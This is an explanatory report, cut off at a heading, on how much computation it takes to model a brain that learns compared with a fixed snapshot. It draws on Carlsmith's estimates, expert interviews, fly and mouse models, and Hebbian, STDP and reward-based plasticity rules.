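# The compute needed to model how the brain learns, compared with reproducing a static snapshot of it

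## The question and the terms it needs

A computer model of a brain can reproduce how that brain responds at one moment, with every connection between its cells fixed, or it can also reproduce how experience changes those responses. Modeling learning takes more computation, but nobody knows how much more. Some researchers expect the increase to be negligible, while others say we can't yet rule out an increase of several orders of magnitude.

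Two groups want the figure, and one of them is people who forecast artificial intelligence. Carlsmith wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) for the grant-making organisation then called Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know when AI systems might match people at various tasks. Earlier forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had asked when affordable computers would equal the brain in raw speed. The obvious objection was that speed is of little use without the right software. In machine learning, that software is produced by training, which means running a system many times while adjusting it, so a forecaster has to consider the compute needed for learning as well as for thinking.

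The other group wants to build brain emulations, computer models that reproduce a brain's inner workings as well as its behaviour. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), neuroscientists hope to study under controlled conditions how perception and memory arise, clinicians want a quick way to test neurological and psychiatric treatments, and others expect AI systems with an architecture like the human brain's. Much of this work requires a model that learns, because a model whose connections never change cannot reproduce the effect of a therapy meant to alter a patient's habits over months.

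### Neurons, spikes and arithmetic

The human brain contains about 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre to its synapses, the places where the fibre meets other cells. When a spike reaches a synapse, it can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. The average size of that change is the synapse's weight.

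Plasticity is any change that activity or experience causes in synapses or neurons. Some changes in synaptic weight fade within seconds, while others last for hours or far longer. Neurons can also become easier or harder to excite, and new synapses can grow while old ones disappear. This last kind, structural plasticity, seems to occur throughout the brain, according to the review *Rewiring of adult neural networks* (2026), so a full account of learning has to cover which connections exist as well as how strong they are.

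A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these per second. "Compute" means the amount of arithmetic a model needs, either as a rate in FLOP/s or as a total in FLOP. In the shorthand used here, 1e14 is a 1 followed by fourteen zeros, and 4e17 is a 4 followed by seventeen zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. In 2020, Carlsmith put a single graphics processor costing about $10,000 at 1e14 FLOP/s, and Fugaku, a supercomputer costing about $1 billion, at 4e17 FLOP/s.

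Brain activity is usually counted in spikes through synapses, where one spike arriving at one synapse counts as one. The total per second is the number of synapses multiplied by the firing rate. Both are uncertain, so this report uses a reference brain with round figures of 1e11 neurons, 1e14 synapses and one spike per neuron per second, which gives 1e14 spikes through synapses per second.

The reference brain's synapse count is low, since most of the counts that Carlsmith found fall between 1e14 and 1e15. Its firing rate is at the high end of the range he adopted, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. For that range he relied on an energy argument by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in each neuron of the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted preferred rates nearer 10.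 His range for the product of synapse count and firing rate is 1e13 to 1e15, and the reference brain is in the middle of it.

### A snapshot and a learner

In September 2019 Carlsmith interviewed Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and computer scientist at McGill University, about the compute needed to model learning. Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Professor Blake Richards, September 20, 2019*, paraphrase what he said. According to the notes, Richards thinks it reasonable to treat two questions separately: how much compute a model needs to behave like a static snapshot of the brain, and what the same model would need in order to learn as a brain learns.

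Richards thought the question about learning very difficult to answer, because neuroscientists disagree about how sophisticated the brain's learning algorithms are. This is partly because they do not know how much human learning is general-purpose, meaning that the same method can learn many kinds of task, including ones that evolution never met. Other learning applies only to particular tasks and relies on an innate prior, which is structure present before experience that makes those tasks easier to learn. If a newborn's brain already has most of the structure needed to recognise faces, a crude method can learn the rest. Evolution provided no such structure for welding or chess, so a method that can learn those as well may have to be more powerful, and perhaps need more computation. Richards leaned towards a fairly powerful method, because people master so many tasks of this kind.

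The distinction is easier to hold on to in symbols. A snapshot computes

output = f(input, activity; w)

where *input* is what arrives from the senses, *activity* is the electrical state of the network at that instant, and *w* stands for everything that normally changes slowly: the weights, the neurons' firing thresholds, the list of which cell connects to which. The function *f* also produces the next moment's activity. In a snapshot *w* is constant.

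The model's activity can still change when *w* is constant. Carlsmith raises the possibility that patterns of firing in a network with static weights store short-term memories. If so, a snapshot could store a telephone number for as long as the activity lasted, but would retain no trace of it afterwards.

A learner computes *f* and something else besides:

w(t+1) = U(w(t), activity, feedback)

*U* is the update rule, the formula that calculates each weight's new value from the signals available at that synapse. *Feedback* is any signal about how things turned out, such as reward, pain or a visible mistake. The experts disagree about how much compute *U* needs. A simple rule might depend only on whether the two neurons on either side of a synapse fired close together. A demanding rule has to solve credit assignment, the problem of working out which of 1e14 synapses should change, and in which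 direction, to improve behaviour, even when a synapse is many steps away from the muscles.

Learning overhead is the compute a model needs with learning switched on divided by the compute it needs with learning switched off, or (compute for *f* + compute for *U*) / compute for *f*. The overhead is 1.1 if *U* needs a tenth as much compute as *f*, 2 if they need the same amount, and 1,001 if *U* needs a thousand times as much.

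How often *U* is applied matters as much as its formula. If the reference brain applies *U* at a synapse each time a spike arrives there, it makes 1e14 applications per second. Applying it at every synapse every millisecond makes 1e17 per second, and applying it once a day makes only about 1e9. These figures are based on round numbers, but the highest and lowest differ by nearly eight orders of magnitude, even before the formula is specified.

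Where *w* begins is partly a matter of choice. Changes that fade within seconds fit naturally under activity, and a snapshot can include them, but Carlsmith counts them as learning. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on a scale of plasticity instead of drawing a single dividing line. The scale runs from a completely static network, through short-lived changes and then lasting ones that depend on spike timing, to the growth and pruning of connections.

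The snapshot is also better understood because researchers can measure a good deal of *w*. Electron microscopes can image brain tissue finely enough to show single synapses, and in one region of mouse cortex the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength. But the tissue has to be dead and cut into very thin slices, so each brain yields only one picture of *w*, which does not reveal the rule that produced it. Zanichelli and colleagues compare this to having a single satellite photograph of the Earth when one wants a video, and they judge that the field still largely cannot track changes in *w* reliably.

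### Four quantities that people confuse

A phrase like "the compute of a human brain" can refer to at least four different things.

The snapshot rate is the compute needed to run *f*, and the learner rate is the compute needed to run *f* and *U* together, both in FLOP/s. Carlsmith aimed to estimate the learner rate, because the brain can learn new tasks and an estimate that covers everything the brain can do has to include learning. He granted that tying one's shoes takes little learning once one knows how, and that many tasks end before the slower kinds of plasticity have had time to act. He also called the compute needed for learning one of the largest uncertainties in his estimate.

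The lifetime total is the learner rate multiplied by the time spent learning, so it is measured in FLOP rather than FLOP per second. A thirty-year-old has lived for about 1e9 seconds, so their total is about a billion times the rate. A computer must match the rate to keep pace with a living brain, but a slower one could still complete the total by running for longer. Carlsmith gives an example of a similar gap in machine learning. ResNet-152, a program that sorts images by what they depict, needs about 1e10 FLOP per image and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

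Search cost is the compute used to find the learning method. The compute for training ResNet-152 once does not include earlier trials of other network designs and training procedures. Natural selection carried out the search for the brain's learning method over hundreds of millions of years, and measuring one person's brain would not reveal how much compute that search took. A low learner rate does not imply a low search cost, because an update rule might add only one FLOP per spike through a synapse and still be extremely hard to find. Carlsmith leaves search cost out of his main estimate, which assumes that the right software exists, and he warns that creating it may be very hard.

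AI forecasters need all of these except perhaps the snapshot rate, since someone has to find and train a system before anyone can run it. People building emulations hope to avoid most of the lifetime total, because if a scan of an adult brain supplies *w*, the model starts with thirty years of learning. It still needs *U* to learn anything more.

### Two standards of success

Whether a model has the right *U* depends on what the model is for. By the human-level standard, it has to learn about as fast as a person, across as wide a range of tasks, and to about the same level. Carlsmith uses a standard of this kind. His target, which he calls a task-functional model, has to replicate what a generic human brain can do, and he leaves aside whether it would continue any particular person's identity. The model may therefore use an update rule quite unlike the brain's, which could take more or less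 compute, as long as the results are as good. Evidence about the brain then shows that a certain amount of compute is enough, but doesn't rule out a better design that needs less.

To meet the individual standard, a model must learn as one particular brain would have, including its slowness, forgetting and bad habits. A model that learned faster than the original would therefore fail, even though it would meet the human-level standard. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex “fidelity“ tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, see no fundamental reason why a simulation of an individual brain could not behave indistinguishably from the original.

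People who discuss emulation do not always require an exact match. In MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on whole brain emulation* (2014), the interviewer Luke Muehlhauser defined success as "social role-fit emulation", a criterion from an earlier roadmap for the field, to set aside questions of consciousness. Judging by its name, this criterion is whether the emulation can take a person's place among other people, which seems much looser.

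Under the individual standard, a fair test can only check whether the model's path looks like one the original might have taken, because synapses are noisy. An arriving spike releases a synapse's chemicals only some of the time, and at some synapses less than one time in ten. If the same brain could live the same month twice, its path would differ each time. A test lasting a few seconds may be unable to distinguish a snapshot from a learner, but over years even a slight error in *U* can accumulate.

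### One example: learning to juggle

Suppose a thirty-year-old woman who has never juggled tries it with three balls and drops them after a few throws. She practises for an hour a day, and a month later she can keep them in the air for a minute.

A snapshot of her brain from the first morning would fumble much as she did. It could lunge after a stray ball, because reacting takes only *f*, but its five-hundredth attempt would be about as bad as its first. A snapshot from the end of the month would juggle three balls competently but never progress to four. The two would need about the same compute to run, assuming that her neurons fire about as often in both. Her new skill is a difference in *w*, which the snapshot rate does not measure.

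A model of the month in between has to run at the learner rate. Each dropped ball is feedback, and *U* has to turn it into changes at particular synapses. She may have thrown too low, released the ball late or looked at the wrong ball, but all the neurons involved were active within the same second or so.

Her thirty hours of practice come to about 1e5 seconds, a ten-thousandth of the 1e9 she has lived. That practice is only part of the learning that juggling requires, since she could already stand, follow a moving object and catch when she started. A model that began as a newborn would have to learn those skills too, which would take close to the compute needed to model her whole life, while one that began from a scan of her brain would need only enough compute to model the month of practice.

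Neither sum includes the compute needed to find her update rule, because she was born with it. A laboratory that did not know the rule would have to test candidates. If it tested a thousand, each by simulating a newborn up to the age of thirty, it would use a thousand times the lifetime total.

By the human-level standard, the model succeeds if it learns to juggle three balls with roughly as much practice as people need, and if the same method also works for piano and algebra. It may favour a different hand from the person being modelled. By the individual standard, it should drift forward as it throws if she does, get stuck at about the same stage as she would, and lose interest in week three if she would.

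## The cost of running a brain whose connections no longer change

Running a snapshot of the juggler's brain requires computing what each arriving spike does to the receiving neuron and when each neuron fires. Carlsmith estimates the compute for these two tasks separately, and both estimates range from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, though for different reasons.

### What a spike does at a synapse

The estimate for synapses multiplies his ranges for synapse count and firing rate by the 1 to 100 FLOP needed to model the effect of each spike.

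Low end: 1e14 synapses × 0.1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP = 1e13 FLOP/s

High end: 1e15 synapses × 1 spike per second × 100 FLOP = 1e17 FLOP/s

Many older estimates assumed firing rates of around 100 spikes per second, which Carlsmith thinks is too high. Lennie's energy calculation gives an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex, or 0.94 if every assumption underestimates the energy a spike uses. Direct recordings may overestimate the average because they tend to pick up the most active neurons. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex fire so rarely that recordings can miss them. If the true average were 10 spikes per second, the high end of the compute estimate would rise to 1e18 FLOP/s.

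The figure of 1 FLOP comes from treating the synapse as a single stored number, its weight. When a spike arrives, the model adds the weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. This takes one addition and no multiplication, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. The addition can also be less precise than a standard FLOP, which uses 32 bits. Estimates of the information in a synapse's strength range from a quarter of a bit to about 5 bits or more, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough.

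At a real synapse, the effect of a spike fades over some milliseconds, so whether two spikes add up depends on how close together they arrive. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike to model this decay. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 covers that, with some room for anything else he may have missed.

Two of the experts he consulted gave similar figures. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, expects a model could simplify the time course or leave it out. His best guess is still 10 to 100 FLOP, because a synapse's response might also depend on its recent spikes, on the ions around it and on neuromodulators, chemicals that influence whole groups of neurons. He would find thousands of FLOP per spike very strange, partly because a synapse can hold only a limited number of mechanisms,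 each of them noisy. The computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter thought 1 to 100 low-precision operations sounded about right, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019*.

These figures include no compute for synapses between spikes. Some simulations instead recalculate every synapse every millisecond, which takes 1e17 to 1e18 updates per second, multiplied by the FLOP each update needs. Carlsmith considers this unnecessary as long as the weight stays the same between spikes. Weights in a simple snapshot are constant by definition, but synapses in a model that learns may need calculations between spikes.

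### When a neuron fires

Carlsmith points out that the compute for the neuron itself may be too large to ignore, although a neuron has a thousand or more synapses and Pearlmutter thought the neuron's share would be "in the noise". Carlsmith's estimate counts synaptic computation per spike, while most neuron models update at fixed time steps. In the reference brain, each neuron has 1,000 synapses and each synapse receives one spike per second, so 1,000 spikes arrive every second. A model that recalculates the neuron's voltage every millisecond also does so 1,000 times per second. Whichever of the two calculations takes more operations therefore accounts for more of the compute.

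Neuron models differ greatly in how much compute they need. The simplest is the ReLU, a unit from artificial neural networks that adds up its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Eugene Izhikevich's model has two equations and can reproduce many firing patterns seen in real neurons, such as firing that slows down under a steady input. The Hodgkin-Huxley model tracks the flow of several kinds of ions through the cell's membrane. A deep neural network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained in 2020 to imitate a single neuron is among the models that need the most compute.

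| Neuron model | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10 ms | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 ms | 1.3e15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, without dendrites | 120 | 0.1 ms | 1.2e17 |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 1e7 | 1 ms | about 1e21 |

Carlsmith took the two middle counts from a 2004 paper by Izhikevich and did not verify them.

Beniaguev and colleagues started with a very detailed computer model of one type of cell from the cortex. They then looked for an artificial network that could predict the model's output, millisecond by millisecond, from the spikes arriving at its synapses. They settled on a network with seven layers. When they removed the currents through NMDA receptors from the cell model, a network with one hidden layer was enough, so most of the difficulty came from those receptors.

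There are several reasons not to multiply this result by 1e11 and treat it as the compute needed to run a brain. Beniaguev and colleagues think a smaller network could probably do the same job. Theirs predicts the cell's voltage as well as its spikes, which may be more than a working brain model needs, and it was imitating another model, not a living cell. Predicting a system can also take far more computation than the system itself performs, and Carlsmith gives the example of a supercomputer predicting a hurricane. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test: teaching a living cell of this type a task that such a network can do, like classifying handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the high figure. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

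The wider disagreement is about dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input. A branch can combine its inputs in complicated ways before they reach the cell body, and in one set of measurements in live animals, dendrites produced spikes five to ten times as often as cell bodies did. Another adviser, Dario Amodei, argued that the dendrites' tree shape limits the compute needed, because a tree can't have more points where inputs combine than it has inputs. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, at 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for the non-linear step that follows. The neuron needs 1,010 FLOP without dendrites and 1,120 with ten branches. Even a branch for every input would raise the total only about elevenfold.

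As Carlsmith acknowledges, the example understates the share of compute that goes to the branches, because it counts all 1,000 inputs at every step. In the reference brain, only about one spike reaches a neuron each millisecond. Recalculating a hundred branches every millisecond at 11 FLOP each would take 1,100 FLOP, compared with one FLOP for the spike. For the whole brain, that comes to about 1.1e17 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the Hodgkin-Huxley model.

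Carlsmith's best guess is that the brain's tasks require less compute than running a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron. His estimates for firing range from 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, and he calls the Izhikevich figure a decent default. Simpler models have predicted spikes fairly well. One matched the timing of 96% of a detailed model's spikes to within 2 milliseconds. In laboratory dishes, the best simple models predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, a common type in the cortex. But neurons in a dish may behave differently from those in a live brain, and neuroscientists don't agree on how detailed a model has to be.

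A model would need less compute if it didn't have to recalculate at every step. Christiano suggested collecting a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then calculating all its output spikes at once. Sarpeshkar appears to count the 1,200 FLOP for a millisecond of the Hodgkin-Huxley model only when the neuron fires. For the reference brain, that would come to 1.2e14 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the figure in the table.

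### The total for the reference brain

The rest of the calculation is simple arithmetic on the round figures, using 1 FLOP per spike through a synapse and Izhikevich neurons.

Synapses: 1e14 spikes through synapses per second × 1 FLOP = 1e14 FLOP/s

Neurons: 1e11 neurons × 1,000 steps per second × 13 FLOP = 1.3e15 FLOP/s

The neurons and synapses together need 1.4e15 FLOP/s, and the neurons account for 93% of it. At 100 FLOP per spike, the synapses would need 1e16 FLOP/s, more than the neurons. The two would need equal compute at 13 FLOP per spike.

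The choice of neuron model also affects the learning overhead, which is the compute for the snapshot and the update rule together divided by the compute for the snapshot alone. Suppose a rule needs 10 FLOP per spike through a synapse, or 1e15 FLOP/s in total. Added to the snapshot's 1.4e15 FLOP/s, it gives an overhead of about 1.7. With ReLUs, the snapshot would need only 1.1e14 FLOP/s, and the same rule would give an overhead of about 10. With Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, the overhead would be about 1.01.

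Performing 1.4e15 FLOP/s would take fourteen of the $10,000 graphics processors that Carlsmith described in 2020. Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory capacity and the speed at which processors can exchange data, rather than arithmetic, as the main hardware obstacle to simulating a mammal's brain. Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory he needed to store the synaptic weights in his large simulation, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

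### A fly and part of a mouse

Researchers have built fixed-weight models of much smaller systems, and some predict real activity well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the central brain of a fruit fly, with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses, using wiring taken from electron microscope images. Connections between neurons are stronger in the model when they have more synapses, and the predicted type of chemical messenger determines whether they excite or inhibit. Each neuron adds up its inputs, leaks charge and fires at a threshold.

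Instead of training the model, the team set its one adjustable number, which controls the strength of all the synapses together. They chose a value at which stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times per second brings MN9, a neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube, to about 80% of its maximum firing rate.

To test the model, they activated 106 cell types in it one at a time and checked whether MN9 fired. They then used light to activate the same types in live flies. The model predicted that 11 types would trigger MN9 and that the other 95 would not. In the live flies, 10 of the 11 made the flies extend the tube, but 4 of the 95 did too. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, the model was right 91% of the time. Without this experiment, in which most cell types have no effect and are easy to predict, the figure is 84%.

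Earlier work had suggested that a little-understood group of taste neurons attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted instead that these neurons would suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it. The model's performance depended on the details of the wiring. When Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, compared with all 100 when the strengths were correct.

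Izhikevich gives a range of 5 to 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond for simple models of this kind, so the fly model's 127,400 neurons need only roughly 0.6 to 1.7 billion FLOP/s. Yet simulating one second of sugar tasting took about five minutes on a single processor thread, 300 times slower than real time. Shorter time steps and software overheads probably explain much of why it ran slower than the estimate suggests.

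In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) ignored the wiring and instead trained an artificial network to predict how neurons in the mouse visual cortex respond to videos. They trained the main part of the network, the core, on data from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice, which had watched more than 900 minutes of video in total. They then froze the core and, for each new mouse, fitted only the parts that deal with where the mouse was looking, how its running and pupil size affected its responses, and how the core's output relates to each of its neurons.

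Each prediction's score was its correlation with the recorded activity, scaled so that 1 is the best possible result given the noise in the neurons. With the frozen core, less than 30 minutes of data from a new mouse was enough for a median score above 0.65, while models trained from scratch on one mouse needed over an hour. The frozen core also improved predictions for moving dots, noise patterns and other kinds of images that were not used in training. Much of what these neurons do must therefore be shared across mice, and fixed parameters can capture a good deal of it.

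### What a good fit leaves open

Neither model was tested on anything that depends on lasting learning. The fly simulations lasted one second each and covered feeding and grooming responses. The mice watched a screen with their heads held still. Good predictions under those conditions provide evidence about *f* but little about the update rule, *U*.

They are also incomplete evidence about *f*. Every neuron in the fly model is silent until something stimulates it, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own has no effect, which seems to be why the model missed at least one cell type. The model also leaves out neuromodulators. It relies on a guess that the chemical glutamate always inhibits neurons, because nobody can yet predict across a whole fly brain where it excites them instead. When Shiu and colleagues made glutamate excitatory, the false-alarm rate in the test of 106 cell types rose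 from 1% to 16%, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

Published accuracy figures may also leave out neurons that are hard to predict. For *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, researchers recorded 29,608 neurons in the visual cortex of six mice but analysed only the 14,504 that responded reliably to repeats of the same image. Excluding neurons whose responses look like noise is reasonable, but some of that apparent noise could come from something the experimenters didn't measure.

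How a model achieves its fit strongly affects whether learning can be added later. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces a system's inner workings, from a simulation, which matches only its outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could write in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. The mouse network is also a simulation. Its internal parameters don't correspond to the mouse's synapses, so a biological update rule can't be applied to them. The fly model at least has a number for each connection.

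Even a model with the right kinds of parts can have the wrong synaptic weights. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that drive the stomach's muscles, and models of this circuit produce very similar rhythms with very different weights. Any of these models would work as a snapshot if it only had to reproduce the rhythm. But if the weights could change with learning, two models that behave the same today could respond differently to the same experience and behave differently next month.

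The worm *C. elegans* shows that these problems remain even when a simulation needs little compute. It has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Simulating all of them with Hodgkin-Huxley models would take only about 4e8 FLOP/s, far less than one graphics processor provides. Yet Carlsmith found in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, models could reproduce specific behaviours.

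### Where a snapshot ends

Some synapses change so quickly that a model must include the changes to reproduce even the next second of brain activity accurately. A burst of spikes can use up a synapse's supply of chemical messenger, so later spikes have less effect until the supply recovers. Other synapses briefly become stronger. These changes, called short-term plasticity, last from hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds. Carlsmith notes that they may be involved in working memory, which many ordinary tasks need.

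A snapshot can include it without changing the underlying weight. Let *r* be the fraction of the supply that is ready when a spike arrives, *u* the share of it that each spike uses up, and *τ* the time the supply takes to recover. If the next spike comes after a time *Δt*, it finds

r(next) = 1 − (1 − r × (1 − u)) × e^(−Δt/τ)

and its effect is *w* × *r* instead of *w*. With *u* at 0.5 and *τ* at half a second, a second spike 10 milliseconds after the first finds *r* at 0.51 and has about half the effect. After two seconds *r* is back to 0.99.

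The model needs to calculate this only when a spike arrives. If the exponential counts as ten operations, as Izhikevich assumes, the whole update takes about 18 FLOP, which comes to 1.8e15 FLOP/s for the reference brain. This is a rough count for one simple formula, but it falls well within Carlsmith's range of 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. Pearlmutter also doubted that the dependence on recent spikes would add much, since a synapse probably stores very little information about its recent past.

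A network can also learn without any change in its synapses. Imagine a person choosing repeatedly between two slot machines. A network with fixed weights could store its estimate of each machine's payout in the firing rate of a group of neurons, and adjust the estimate after every play:

estimate(next) = estimate + 0.1 × (payout − estimate)

If a machine with an estimated value of 0.5 pays out 1 ten times in a row, the network's estimate rises to about 0.83 and the network starts to choose that machine more often. The 0.1 is built into the fixed weights and only the activity has changed, so the whole process belongs to *f*, even though an observer would say that the network had learned.

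Language models learn from their prompts in a similar way. Their weights normally stay fixed while people use them, yet a model can often learn an invented word from a few examples and use it correctly for the rest of the conversation. Models acquire this ability during training, while their weights are still changing.

Carlsmith's estimate for signalling already covers learning that happens within neural activity, so including it in *U* would count it twice. If much of human learning happens this way, the update rule itself has to handle only part of what people learn. But it still has to produce weights that make such learning possible and preserve anything that must last after the activity ends.

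People with dense amnesia show how much a brain can do when one kind of lasting learning fails. After damage to the hippocampus and the areas around it, a person may be able to follow a conversation and reason about it, then soon forget that it happened. Many still improve at new physical skills from day to day without remembering the practice, so the juggler might become quite good while believing each morning that she had never tried. Some of an amnesic brain's lasting plasticity therefore still works, so it is not a true snapshot.

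### Whether a trained brain could run on less

All these estimates assume that a snapshot needs every neuron and synapse in the brain. Marblestone suggested to Open Philanthropy that it might not. Perhaps the brain has so many because they make it more likely to find a good solution while learning, and a much smaller computation might approximate that solution once it is found. He added that learning during ongoing experience might be the hard part that requires so many neurons.

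He offered this as a possibility and gave no figure for the saving. Neuroscientists often treat a large population of neurons as many redundant copies of a few important quantities, which gives the idea some support. But a smaller network would still have to contain everything the person knows how to do, and if the compression discarded activity that seemed redundant, it might also damage the ability to learn through changes in activity.

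If Marblestone is right, the learner could need far more compute than the most efficient snapshot, by a much larger factor than the learning overhead suggests. Suppose an update rule takes as much compute as running the reference brain, so that the learner needs 2.8e15 FLOP/s and the overhead is 2. Suppose also, for illustration, that compression reduces the compute needed to run the trained brain a hundredfold, to 1.4e13 FLOP/s. The learner would then need 200 times as much compute as the compressed snapshot, with no change to its update rule.

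Compression would save compute only on what the brain had already learned. A compressed model of the juggler's brain could keep three balls in the air with a fraction of the compute. Teaching it to juggle four might require going back to the full-sized model, letting it practise, and compressing it again.

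## The cost of changing synapses by local rules

To make a snapshot learn, a modeler must add an update rule, and the candidates that need the least compute are local. A local rule calculates a synapse's new weight from what is present at that synapse: the spikes that arrive, the firing of the receiving neuron, the current weight and the chemicals in the surrounding fluid. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, thought that researchers already know the general outlines of synaptic plasticity. He similarly described it as depending on activity on both sides of the synapse and on some outside modulation.

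### Neurons that are active together

In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together. The simplest formula for this is

w(new) = w + η × x × y

where *x* is the recent activity of the sending neuron, *y* is that of the receiving neuron, and *η* is a small number that sets the speed of learning. Each update takes two multiplications and one addition, or 3 FLOP.

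Used alone, this rule gets out of control. A stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire along with the sender, which strengthens the synapse again. A common remedy is to make the growth depend on the weight itself:

w(new) = w + η × y × (x − y × w)

If *x* and *y* are both 1 and *η* is 0.01, a weight of 0.5 rises by 0.005. As the weight approaches 1, the bracketed term approaches zero and the weight stops growing. This version takes 5 FLOP.

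Carlsmith also gives 3 to 5 FLOP per Hebbian update, though he puts a question mark after it. The figure comes from a conversation with Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations and often uses a Hebbian rule that includes an error signal.

A model that updates each weight whenever a spike arrives and whenever the receiving neuron fires makes 2e14 updates per second for the reference brain. At 5 FLOP per update, this takes 1e15 FLOP/s, or 10 FLOP for every spike through a synapse, which is the minimum Sarpeshkar budgeted for learning.

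### Which spike came first

The Hebbian formula ignores the order in which the two neurons fire. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, usually shortened to STDP, takes it into account. If the sender fires just before the receiver, it may have helped to cause the receiver's spike, and the synapse strengthens. If it fires just after, it can't have helped, and the synapse weakens. *Spike-based local synaptic plasticity* (2022), a survey of such rules, describes a version published by Song and colleagues in 2000 as one of the most widely used:

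sender first: change in w = A₊ × e^(−Δt/τ₊)

receiver first: change in w = −A₋ × e^(−Δt/τ₋)

*Δt* is the time between the two spikes, *A₊* and *A₋* set the largest possible changes, and *τ₊* and *τ₋* set how quickly the effect shrinks as the spikes get further apart. If *A₊* is 0.01 and *τ₊* is 20 milliseconds, the weight rises by about 0.006 when the receiver fires 10 milliseconds after the sender, but by less than 0.0001 when it fires 100 milliseconds after.

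Calculating one such update directly takes about 14 FLOP: one subtraction to find *Δt*, one division by *τ*, ten operations for the exponential (the figure Izhikevich used), one multiplication by *A* and one addition to the weight.

A model can track spike timing with two traces, numbers that jump when a neuron fires and then decay. It doesn't need to store a list of past spike times, and a synapse presumably doesn't either. The sender's trace jumps to 1 at each of its spikes and decays at the rate set by *τ₊*, and the receiver's trace does the same with *τ₋*. When the receiver fires, the weight rises by *A₊* times the sender's trace. When a spike arrives from the sender, the weight falls by *A₋* times the receiver's trace. In the survey's version the traces are capped, so each one depends only on how long ago its neuron last fired. Other versions let successive spikes add up.

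Traces also save arithmetic, because the same trace can be used at all of a neuron's synapses if its spikes reach them at about the same time. In the reference brain, decaying two traces per neuron every millisecond takes 2e14 FLOP/s. Each weight update then needs only a multiplication and an addition, which adds 4e14 FLOP/s. The total of 6e14 FLOP/s is about a fifth of the 2.8e15 FLOP/s needed to calculate an exponential at every update.

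There is little doubt about how to compute a rule this simple. *Plastic Arbor* (2024), which presents a framework for simulating many kinds of plasticity, tested its version of STDP against Brian 2, a simulator with a different numerical solver and data representation. The results matched very well. This suggests that two programs given the same rule should produce closely matching weights, but it isn't evidence that real synapses follow the rule.

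### Waiting for a reward

Neither Hebbian learning nor STDP depends on whether the result was good. If the juggler throws a ball too low, both would strengthen the synapses that produced the throw as readily as if it had been a good one. Three-factor rules add a third signal to the activity of the two neurons, usually a neuromodulator such as dopamine, which can indicate that the result was better or worse than expected.

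The ball lands perhaps half a second after the throw, and by then a trace that decays over 20 milliseconds has effectively vanished. A three-factor rule therefore stores an eligibility trace at each synapse, a record that the synapse recently met the conditions for a change. If *E* is this trace, each pairing of spikes updates it:

E(new) = E × e^(−Δt/τE) + the change that STDP would have made

Here *Δt* is the time since the last update and *τE* is the trace's decay time. The weight itself changes only in proportion to the reward signal *M*:

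change in w = M × E

Suppose the throw leaves a trace of 0.006 at one synapse and *τE* is one second. After half a second, the trace has decayed to 0.0036. The weight then rises by 0.0036 if the catch succeeds (*M* = 1) and falls by the same amount if the ball drops (*M* = −1). After five seconds, less than 1% of the trace remains, so praise from a friend at the end of the session would barely change the weight.

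An eligibility trace depends on both of the neurons a synapse connects, so synapses can't share it as they can the traces used for STDP. The reference brain needs 1e14 eligibility traces. The reward signal can be a single number for a whole region, which takes little compute but gives every synapse there the same information. A rule that sends each neuron its own error signal needs extra compute to calculate and deliver those signals.

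Carlsmith cites three-factor rules as a reason not to assume that rare changes take little compute to model. A synapse's weight might change only once an hour, but its eligibility trace has to be accurate whenever dopamine arrives.

### Counting by spike or by millisecond

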